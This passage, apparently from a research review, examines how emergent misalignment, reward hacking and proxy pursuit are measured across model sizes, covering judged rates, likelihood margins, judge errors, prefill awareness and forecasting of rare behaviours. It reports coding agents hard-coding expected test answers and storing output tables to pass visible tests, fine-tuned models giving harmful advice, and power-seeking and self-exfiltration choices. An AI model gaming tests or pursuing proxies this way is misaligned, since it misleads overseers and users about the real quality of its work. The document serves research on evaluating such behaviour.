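The gradient result needs as much caution. The difference between the two versions was only about 7 percent of the effect they shared. A first training step on harmless chat would have raised the margin faster than one on insecure code, and so would a step on insecure code with the answers shuffled among the prompts, so a rising margin alone is not evidence of misalignment. Nadaf could draw a conclusion only because the two datasets contained the same code, a control that a comparison of raw margins between model sizes lacks.

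Another of Nadaf's experiments shows that a likelihood can rise sharply without a matching change in behaviour. One model trained on bad data from four domains, and another trained on the same amount of harmless data. The log-probability of the fixed misaligned answers rose by 128 nats in the first model and by 115 in the second, but the judge rated 26.9 percent of the first model's answers as misaligned and only 1.0 percent of the second's.

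Subtracting the aligned answer's log-probability should remove some of this general rise, but it can also reverse a conclusion. Nadaf compared training on all four domains together with merging four separately trained models. The effect of joint training was 12.6 nats larger when measured by the misaligned answers alone, but 9.2 nats smaller when measured by the full margin, because the aligned answers had also become more probable.

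### Margins near zero and frequent misaligned answers

Haseeb and Tahir found a starker mismatch, this time using both measures on the same questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Each of the three resulting models wrote 16 answers to each of nine questions, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. They also measured per-token margins on fixed answers to those questions.

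They then replaced the outputs of some of each model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, with those of the same heads in the original model. The last two columns show how this changed the judged rate and the margin.

| Fine-tuned on | Judged misaligned | Average margin per token | Change in judged rate (five heads replaced) | Change in margin (three heads replaced) |
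|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | −0.009 | −16.0 points | −0.057 |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 0.013 | −38.2 points | −0.120 |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | −0.022 | −30.6 points | −0.100 |

The average margins are per token, so applying the logistic function to them does not give the probability of a misaligned answer. The result, 49 to 50 percent, roughly agrees with the judge only by coincidence. If both answers had 150 tokens, a margin of −0.022 per token would be −3.3 nats in total, or odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the aligned text.

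The averages also don't show how widely margins varied between questions. The medical model's margins ranged from −0.33 to 0.62 per token, and one question had a margin of at least 0.50 in all three models. Without that question, all three averages would be between about −0.06 and −0.09.

Both results can hold mainly because a model can express the same attitude in many different words. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible misaligned answers with a probability of 0.0004 each, and ten possible aligned answers with a probability of 0.06 each. It gives a misaligned answer 40 percent of the time. But if a researcher compares one answer of each kind, the aligned one is 150 times as likely, which seems to imply a misaligned rate of 0.7 percent. The problem is milder for exam questions scored by the probability of specific wrong options, because no other answers are allowed.

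The fixed answers may also represent the wrong kind of misbehaviour. The medical model wrote all of them, so the finance model might have given a low probability to the medical model's harmful answer but still been likely to write a different harmful answer. A single pair of answers per question cannot cover the variety of ways models misbehave. Domingues and colleagues found that models often misbehave differently even when their overall judged rates are identical. They scored eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase from fine-tuning. Between two fine-tuned models with the same overall rate, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 from sampling noise.

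Zero is also an arbitrary reference point for these margins. On two other sets of questions, Haseeb and Tahir found that fine-tuning had raised the average margin by 0.29 to 0.47 per token. If the increase was similar on the nine test questions, the original model's margin was well below zero, and a margin near zero after fine-tuning reflects a large shift towards the misaligned answers.

The two measures in the table agree better on changes than on levels. Replacing heads lowered both in all three models, most for finance and least for medicine. A change in the margin may therefore be a better guide to behaviour than the margin itself, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three models with different numbers of heads.

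Judged answers and likelihoods would still sometimes disagree even if answers were one word long and judges never made mistakes, because a model that samples its words does not always write the most probable one. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) analyses this for tests of whether language models use the right pronouns for people. How often the two measures disagree depends on how dominant the most probable next word is.

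### Errors in judging

Judging answers has the advantage of measuring what a user would read, and judges can be fairly accurate. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a judge model with people who labelled 320 answers without knowing which experimental condition they came from. The judge flagged 85.1 percent of the misaligned answers and cleared 98.9 percent of the others.

Even this error rate distorts a trend. A true rate of 40 percent would appear as about 35 percent, and a true rate of zero as 1.1 percent. If 1 percent of answers were really misaligned, more than half of those the judge counted would be false alarms. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them:

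true rate ≈ (measured rate − 0.011) / (0.851 − 0.011)

The correction is valid only if the judge is equally accurate for every model. If larger models wrote subtler harmful answers, the judge might miss more of them, and misalignment would seem to fall with size.

The cut-off matters at least as much. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored identical answers and got misaligned rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. Many of Nadaf's scores were exactly 30, which shows why that last detail can matter so much. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless but unusual data, and still found misalignment rates of 5.9 percent with unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5 percent with toilet humour. Nadaf's rates for insecure and educational code are similar, so they may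 partly reflect the effect of training on any unusual data.

Averaging the alignment scores avoids the need for a cut-off, while Domingues and colleagues keep the cut-off and test whether changing it alters the ranking of models. Neither method helps if the judge counts other faults as misalignment. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ordinary datasets and read the answers that the standard judge had marked as misaligned. A model trained on fiction answered a serious question about diving with a rambling story. A model trained on customer support assured a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which looks more like a factual error than an attempt to cause harm. When Hao and Andrews described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore such cases,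 the measured rates of misalignment fell.

Jan Betley replied that the importance of these errors depends on the claim. A few clear examples can show that emergent misalignment exists, and it then matters little whether the reported rate is 15 percent or 5, but researchers who claim that one model has more of it than another must rule out these errors as the cause of the difference. A trend across model sizes is a comparison between models, and the errors can be large. In one of Nadaf's fine-tuned models, excluding answers about the training topic cut the rate from 33.7 to 22.6 percent.

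### Errors in likelihoods

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) bring up the dispute over emergent abilities and object that alignment has no continuous, smooth and calibrated metric. The likelihood margin is continuous and can register small changes while the judged rate stays at zero. But it isn't calibrated, since nobody has a general way to convert nats into a rate of misaligned answers. It also still depends on the judge, which chose the fixed answers. Nadaf acknowledges this circularity and a skew in the questions, about a quarter of which involve vulnerable users or medical advice.

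Answer length is hard to control. Nadaf first limited the length difference within each pair to 16 tokens, then 32, but these limits excluded the most clearly misaligned answers, which tended to be long. At the final limit of 96 tokens, a difference of half a nat per token would total 48 nats, more than the rise in the margin from training on insecure code. Subtracting the original model's margin removes most of this length effect, unless fine-tuning also changes how long the model's answers tend to be.

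Answer length can distort the results of judged tests too. Rao and colleagues alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. After a little training on safe answers, the model seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

Models that reason before they answer are a further difficulty. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the reasoning that might come before it:

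p(answer | question) = Σ p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning)

The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning, so researchers have to sample some and average the probabilities, not the margins. Scoring the answer straight after the question skips the reasoning and tests the model in a way nobody uses it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) similarly argues that first-token probabilities for lettered options do not measure the answer a model reaches after reasoning.

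Scoring by likelihood also requires access to token probabilities, while a judge needs only the text of the answer. *MORABLES* (2025) reported that OpenAI's interface gave the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, but that Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and two reasoning models offered nothing comparable. Those models are now old, but the limitation applies to any model whose developer keeps token probabilities private.

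### Models that notice text they did not write

To score a fixed answer, researchers present a model with text as if the model had written it. They do the same when they *prefill* an answer by writing its beginning and letting the model continue. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models detect that they didn't write such text. They asked harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept those on which its preference stayed the same across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice.

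Claude Opus 4.5 identified inserted text in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the researchers put it, and never flagged its own text. It also often returned to its original preference without reporting anything wrong, and it did this or hedged 48.6 percent of the time when the inserted text was part of its reasoning. A mismatch in style mainly made the models more likely to flag the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly made them more likely to return to their own answer.

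In a test with transcripts of serious misbehaviour, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88 percent of them. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that the model had written, so they could not measure how often it would deny writing those.

A model's ability to recognise text it did not write could distort a likelihood margin, because the probability of each token depends on the text before it. If a model reads a harmful sentence that it supposedly wrote and is inclined to continue with "Wait, that's wrong", it will give the next harmful sentence a low probability. The margin would then understate how readily the model would continue a harmful answer it had started itself. If larger models are better at recognising such text, the margin could fall with size while their own behaviour stayed the same. The same concern applies to importance sampling, which uses supplied text to estimate how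 often rare behaviour occurs.

Wang and colleagues did not measure likelihood margins, so the size of this effect is unknown. Only four of the models they tested detected inserted text better than chance, and small open models may hardly react to it. Some of the apparent awareness also came from flaws in the tests. The testing software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2, which Claude Opus 4.5 cited as a clue. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. Judging free answers avoids the problem of inserted text because the model writes the whole answer itself.

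### One model size at a time

Most of these studies use a single model size: 3 billion parameters for Haseeb and Tahir, 4 billion for Hao and Andrews, and 14 billion for both Nadaf and Rao and colleagues. Haseeb and Tahir's three models gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 percent of the time on a broad set of 168 questions. In a short test by Nadaf, three published 14-billion-parameter models trained on the same kinds of advice did so 7 to 29 percent of the time. The two tests used different judges, questions and coherence cut-offs, so the difference in rates may not be due to size.

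Nadaf calculates a rate of 45.4, 50.4 or 58.3 percent from the same 700 answers, depending on the averaging method and whether answers close to the training topics count. The likelihood results are even harder to combine across papers, because Nadaf adds up log-probabilities over whole answers, while Haseeb and Tahir average them per token.

Domingues and colleagues applied the same procedure to eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, but they trained each model only once on each dataset and measured emergent misalignment only with judged answers. Their results can show whether judged misalignment varies with size, but not whether a likelihood margin would follow the same trend.

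## Trends in unwanted behaviour across model sizes under different metrics

Several studies have varied model size or capability while measuring other kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as misreading a task, making inconsistent errors or hacking a reward. Few of these studies directly measure whether a model pursues a proxy, but their results show how much a trend can depend on the metric.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

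The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks out of 99 submissions and reports results for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. These models are long out of date, and on some of the tasks performance recovered at larger sizes.

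McKenzie and colleagues point out that one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, is close to goal misgeneralization. The prompt gives ten worked examples of judging whether someone was right to take a bet. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, but in all ten examples the good bets win and the bad ones lose. In the test question, the outcome doesn't match the expected value. A man with a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of earning $5 plays and earns the $5. The proxy is judging the bet by its outcome, although the model picks it up from the prompt and not from training. Models trained with up to roughly 10^22 operations did about as well as guessing. Many models trained with more did worse than guessing, which means they were following the proxy.

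The contest scored ten of the winning tasks, including this one, by *classification loss*. This is the average negative log-probability of the right option, after rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1. With two options, the loss on one question depends only on the log-odds margin in favour of the wrong answer:

loss = ln(1 + e^margin)

The loss is a graded measure, but it changes little while the intended answer is well ahead. Margins of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 nats give losses of 0.02, 0.13, 0.69, 2.13 and 4.02, so a shift from −4 to −2 adds 0.11, while a shift from 2 to 4 adds 1.89.

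Accuracy can also improve while loss gets worse. Suppose a small model answers eight out of ten questions correctly, giving the correct option a probability of 0.8 on those eight and 0.4 on the other two. A larger model answers nine correctly with a probability of 0.9, but gives the correct option a probability of only 0.01 on the tenth. Accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent, while the average loss worsens from 0.36 to 0.56. McKenzie and colleagues scored the eleventh task, Prompt Injection, by loss alone, and they raise the possibility that a worsening trend there could come partly from growing confidence in wrong answers.

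Accuracy has a different weakness, which showed up on the task Modus Tollens. A typical question states that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog, then asks whether it is correct to conclude that John doesn't have a pet. The right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes". In most model families, the smaller models scored close to 100 percent and the larger ones close to 0. The researchers also tested one Anthropic family, with sizes from 1.6 million to 51.5 billion parameters, at 15 points during training, and accuracy flipped several times at every size.

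McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small differences can have a large effect because the labels are one-sided. If a model shifts from favouring "Yes" by 0.1 nats to favouring "No" by 0.1 nats on this kind of prompt, the probability of "Yes" falls only from 52.5 to 47.5 percent and the loss rises only from 0.64 to 0.74, but accuracy drops from 100 percent to zero when every right answer is "Yes". If half the right answers were "No", accuracy would stay at 50 percent.

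The small models' perfect scores are therefore no evidence that they could follow the argument, and the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much the models changed. The direction of the trend is more credible because it recurred across model families. A proxy test in which the proxy's answer is always "Yes" would have the same weakness.

### A false trend in log-odds

The contest also offered a log-odds metric, which none of the winners used. It measures how much a change of prompt, such as mentioning a different demographic group, shifts a model's preference between two responses. McKenzie and colleagues warn that it can falsely suggest that behaviour worsens with size. If the two prompts amount to different tasks, and models improve faster on the first than on the second, the difference between them grows even though performance hasn't worsened on either.

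In this invented example, Q is the original prompt, S is the altered one, and the log-odds are those of the right answer.

| Model | Log-odds on Q | Log-odds on S | Difference | Right on Q | Right on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 98% | 73% |
| 4 (largest) | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 99.8% | 82% |

Each model does better than the last on both prompts, but the difference between the prompts grows by 1.5 nats with each step up in size, so the altered prompt seems to do more harm to larger models. In percentage points, the difference is 0, 26, 25 and 18 from the smallest model to the largest, so the harm seems to peak at the second model and then shrink.

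The log-odds margin between a proxy and an intended action compares two actions after the same prompt, so it avoids this problem unless a researcher subtracts a baseline. Suppose the margin on neutral prompts falls from −2 to −6 nats as models grow, and the margin on prompts that make the proxy tempting falls from −1 to −2. The difference rises from 1 to 4 nats, although the larger models choose the proxy less often even when it is tempting (12 percent of the time, down from 27). The contest asked anyone using the metric to run control experiments showing that the effect did not come from irrelevant differences between the prompts, such as their length. Publishing both margins along with the difference would also expose the false trend.

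### Consistent and random errors

Two models can have the same outcome rate, pooled over all answers, and still fail in very different ways. Suppose each answers 100 two-option questions many times and chooses the proxy in 30 percent of all answers. The first always chooses it on 30 of the questions and never on the rest, perhaps because it follows a wrong rule that applies only to those 30. The second chooses it 30 percent of the time on every question, perhaps because it is partly guessing.

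The split that Hägele and colleagues make between consistent and random error does tell them apart:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = total variance / total error

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is the scatter of individual answers around that average. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and an incoherence of 1 means its errors are all inconsistent.

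If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, a question with failure rate p has an error of p, a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). Both models have an average error of 0.3. The first has a failure rate of 1 on its 30 bad questions, so its incoherence is 0. The second has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21 on every question, so its incoherence is 0.7.

The incoherence of a single question is 1 − p, where p is the failure rate, so infrequent failures always look random. If the failure rate on every question falls from 50 to 10 percent as models grow, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 only because failures have become rarer. An agent that pursues a proxy in one episode out of ten would also score 0.9, even if it pursued the proxy consistently throughout that episode.

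For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues use a version based on log-probabilities, which strengthens this effect. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when each sample is a single answer, this version's average falls almost entirely on the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias disappears and the whole error counts as variance. A model that chooses the proxy in 45 percent of samples and the right answer in the rest would score about 1, compared with 0.55 under squared error. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with squared error, so their findings do not depend on the log-probability version alone, but both versions depend on how often a model fails.

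The main test of model size used 5,700 questions from MMLU and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The questions were grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell more slowly on the hardest questions, so it tended to make up a growing share of the error there. This share, called incoherence, can grow even while variance falls. If squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, incoherence rises from 33 to 50 percent.

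Incoherence fell on the easiest questions, possibly because larger models stopped making occasional slips but still always got a few questions wrong. Rarer failures cannot explain the fall, because on their own they would have raised incoherence.

The trend on the hardest questions also varied between families. On MMLU, Gemma 3 models tended to become more incoherent with size, as Qwen3 did, but Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that experiments which group questions by reasoning length cannot establish the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that long reasoning goes with difficult questions, so they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. This answers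 part of the objection, but the effect of model size remains uncertain.

A clearer trend appeared in small networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, trained to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger networks had apparently learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently over thousands of steps.

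None of these tests shows whether a model is pursuing a particular proxy, because bias includes any consistent departure from the right answer. Hägele and colleagues propose dividing bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the training objective's departure from what the designers intended. Goal misgeneralization belongs to the first part and reward hacking to the second. They did not measure the parts separately, but they worry that the second will dominate as models become capable enough to reduce both the first part and the variance.

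The incoherence score also describes one trained model at a time, so it does not capture differences between seeds. If half the runs at some size always followed the proxy and the other half never did, every model would still look consistent.

### Reward hacking with size and capability

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A stronger model then judged the answers in several ways, including classifying each as reward hacking or not and scoring it from 0 to 10 against the answer the trained model had given before reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for a reward that checked answers for keywords from a reference answer.

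| Parameters | Judged reward hacking | Average change in score | Share of answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Each column shows a different trend. The hacking rate falls with each increase in model size, the average change has no clear direction, and the share of worse answers falls, rises and falls again. Between 4 and 8 billion parameters, hacking becomes slightly less common, while the average gain falls almost to zero.

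At 32 billion parameters, more than a quarter of the answers got worse, although the reported average improved by 0.22 points. This could happen if, for example, those answers lost two points each on average and the others gained about one point each. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that training had helped slightly.

The share of worse answers is a pass-fail measure with a cut-off at zero, so a loss of a tenth of a point counts as much as a loss of five. Noise in the judge's scores would also make some answers look worse even if training had changed nothing. The 26.4 percent therefore cannot all be attributed to reward hacking, and the judge classified only 11.9 percent of answers as reward hacking.

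With a poorer reward, which scored only the form of the answer, the hacking rate fell from 42.6 percent at 2 billion parameters to 18.3 percent at 32 billion, but the average change was still negative at the largest size (−0.64) and 54.9 percent of answers got worse. The hacking rate also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test with a very easily exploited reward, it fell from 67.2 to 45.5 percent between 2 and 8 billion parameters with one algorithm, but stayed at 67 to 68 percent with another. Yao and colleagues tested only one model family, so even the steady fall in the first column may not hold in others.

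*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) counted how often coding agents cheated on 154 hard programming problems when they could read and edit the test files. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, OpenAI's Codex wrote expected test answers into its program once (0.7 percent) and Anthropic's Claude Code three times (2.1 percent). The 95 percent Wilson intervals, 0.1 to 3.8 percent for Codex and 0.7 to 5.9 percent for Claude Code, overlap heavily. On the nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers, Codex did this four times and Claude Code three times.

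The definition of cheating affects this comparison more than the sample size does. Gabor and colleagues separated cheating from *heuristic solutions*, programs that work on many test cases without solving the general problem. Heuristic solutions made up 20.7 percent of Claude Code's submissions on the clear problems and 0.7 percent of Codex's. Counting them as cheating would raise the cheating rates to 22.8 and 1.4 percent, and increase the difference from threefold to sixteenfold.

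Gabor and colleagues also compared ten models using the same agent software. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the ones that solved more problems cheated less, but across all developers there was no significant trend over time. A falling rate on a fixed set of problems is hard to interpret, because an agent that can solve a problem has little reason to cheat on it. If every model cheated on a tenth of the problems it could not solve, a model that solved 40 percent would have a cheating rate of 6 percent, and one that solved 90 percent would have a rate of 1 percent. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead be cheating on harder tasks.

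A graded measure still depends on capability. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined those features. The reward-hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. The average gap shrank as the models' general capability rose, but it stayed above zero for the strongest models.

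Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the trend comes almost entirely from the hidden ones. One agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table, plainly an exploit, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider the database deliberate reward hacking, but it still has a gap of 65 points between its visible and hidden pass rates. The gap may therefore shrink in stronger models mostly because they are better programmers.

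The study also reports the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that the worst tenth of runs exceed. It rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. For changes during an agent's repeated attempts, the researchers compare this percentile with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs and so ignores the worst quarter. If 85 runs out of 100 had a gap of 5 points and 15 had a gap of 90, the interquartile mean would be 5, the ordinary mean about 18 and the 90th percentile 90.

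The effects of capability and size are also easy to confuse with those of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. Relative increases are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a rise of 170 percent could be from 1 to 2.7 percent or from 20 to 54 percent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an exploit rate of 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and zero for Claude Opus 4.5. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, had a rate of only 0.6 percent on such a test. The review draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, since the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

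### False jumps and hidden minorities

Counts and averages can mislead in opposite ways about the same models. Suppose three models of increasing size are tested on 100 prompts. As model size increases, the margin in favour of the proxy falls on 90 prompts and rises on the other 10.

| Model | Margin on 90 prompts | Margin on 10 prompts | Average margin | Greedy proxy rate | Sampled proxy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
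| Small | −3 | −1 | −2.8 | 0% | 7.0% |
| Medium | −4 | 1 | −3.5 | 10% | 8.9% |
| Large | −5 | 3 | −4.2 | 10% | 10.1% |

The margin on the ten prompts rose by two nats at each step in model size, but the greedy count suggests that the problem appeared suddenly in the medium model and then stopped growing. The large model chooses the proxy 95 percent of the time on those ten prompts. Because these harmful cases are a minority, the average margin still falls steadily, which wrongly suggests that the models are becoming safer.

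## Whether graded measures forecast the onset of proxy pursuit

The main practical argument for graded measures is that they can give warning while a pass-fail count is still zero. Researchers have tested this by using results from a few prompts to forecast behaviour across many, and results from early in training to forecast behaviour later. Low probabilities of the behaviour often gave useful warning, but some forecasts were badly wrong because the tests lacked a rare kind of prompt or measured the wrong form of the behaviour. The training experiments mostly concern reward hacking, and no study seems to have used smaller models alone to forecast how often a larger one will pursue a proxy.

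### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, test a model on a small set of prompts and forecast how it will behave on the worst prompt in a much larger set. Even if a test of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, each prompt has some probability of eliciting one, and the highest of these probabilities help predict what would happen in a larger set.

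The method starts by turning each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have scores of −1.53, −0.83, 0.37 and 2.25. The researchers take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each one, the share S of all prompts that score higher. With 1,000 prompts, that share is about one in 1,000 for the top score and one in 100 for the tenth. They then fit a straight line through the ten points:

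ln S = aψ + b

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this scale. To forecast the score that one prompt in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1. Between these two points, −ln p halves from 4.6 to 2.3. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln p halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a probability above 0.32, and one in 100,000 above 0.56. On a two-option question, greedy choice switches at 0.5, which the line reaches at about one prompt in 54,000. A greedy test of the original 1,000 prompts would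 probably have found no such prompt.

The forecast gives a typical worst case, not an upper limit. If one prompt in n exceeds some level, the chance that a sample of n prompts includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63 percent for large n. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar formula to estimate the chance that at least one unseen prompt will exceed a danger threshold.

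Jones and colleagues tested their method on questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model moving its own weights elsewhere). Each question offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, one misaligned and one aligned action. In one, a government agency wants help either analysing data for its existing policies or creating new policies, and the second is the power-seeking answer. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, by generating about 100,000 of them for assistants in different fields and with different tones. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer across 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

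Pooled over the three kinds of question, the forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.06 in base-10 logarithms (a factor of about 1.15). They were too low 23.9 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 0.12 and was too low about nine times out of ten when it used 100 or 200 prompts.

These averages include questions on which a test prompt had already pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5. On questions where none had, which is when a developer needs a forecast, the average error rose to 0.14, or a factor of about 1.5. Forecasts of how many system prompts would make the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative were off by a factor of about 11. When the researchers combined ten questions into one score, the simpler method did about as well.

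With only two options, the elicitation probability is the logistic function of the log-odds margin, so the test is good evidence that margins can be used to predict rare misaligned choices. But the test extrapolates to more prompts for one model, not to larger models. Extreme value theory requires repeated draws from one distribution, which prompts from one source provide, but a larger model is not another draw from the smaller model's distribution. A researcher could fit a and b separately at each model size and look for a trend, but the theory gives no reason to expect that trend to be linear.

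### Prompts that the test set lacks

The forecast did much worse on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, with no trend across model sizes. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

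They trace such errors to noise, curvature in the tail and kinds of prompt missing from the test set. Noise usually pushes the forecast up, because the standard way of ranking the scores makes the fitted line too steep on average. This may explain why the misaligned-action forecasts were too low less than half the time. Curvature can push the forecast either way. A missing kind of prompt makes it too low, possibly by a lot. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a dangerous kind, 100,000 prompts will contain about ten, but a test of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none, in which case the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts.

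Distinguishing situations can be one such missing kind. The corner-seeking agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues did well in ordinary mazes. An agent that makes no mistakes in those mazes has zero regret in every one, so its regrets have no tail to extrapolate from.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

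### Why a rate can take off during training

During reinforcement learning, the rate of a behaviour can rise suddenly because the model itself is changing quickly. When a model produces a rewarded behaviour more often, it receives more reward for it, which makes the behaviour even more likely.

Suppose a model chooses between an exploit and an honest answer, and the exploit earns Δ more reward. If p is the probability of the exploit and η is the learning rate, the simplest form of policy-gradient training changes the log-odds margin in favour of the exploit, at each step, by an average of

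change in margin = η Δ p(1 − p)

While the exploit is rare, the margin moves roughly in proportion to how often the model tries it. With ηΔ set to 1, a margin that starts at −4 nats (an exploit rate of 1.8 percent) takes about 37 steps to reach −3 (4.7 percent), then 15 to reach −2 (12 percent), 7 to reach −1 (27 percent) and 4 to reach zero (50 percent). More than half of the 63 steps pass before the rate reaches 5 percent.

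The margin itself accelerates here, so replacing a count with a graded measure does not remove the take-off. The margin still gives some warning, since it has covered a quarter of the distance to the 50 percent mark when the rate is only 4.7 percent. But a straight line through that first quarter would predict the 50 percent mark at step 146, and the rate actually reaches it at step 63. If the margin started one nat lower, at a rate of 0.7 percent, the take-off would come 96 steps later.

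*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how much reinforcement can change a model. In one experiment, training against a flawed automatic checker raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. Acceptance rose and accuracy fell in all five seeds. A scoring rule could not have produced this change, because accuracy was measured separately and still fell.

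The starting rate need not be high. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only 1.2 percent of about 15,600 fine-tuning examples demonstrated reward hacking, but fine-tuning on this data had a large effect on how much models hacked in later reinforcement learning.

### Starting rates and the timing of onset

If reinforcement amplifies whatever a model already does, the rate of proxy behavior at the start of training should help predict when proxy pursuit begins. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this by secretly rewarding a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest.

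| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks can still emerge, but slowly. The starting frequencies are all multiples of 1/640, so the lowest three probably come from one, two and three stories out of 640 and are very imprecise. The time taken also wasn't inversely proportional to starting frequency, since "copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as long.

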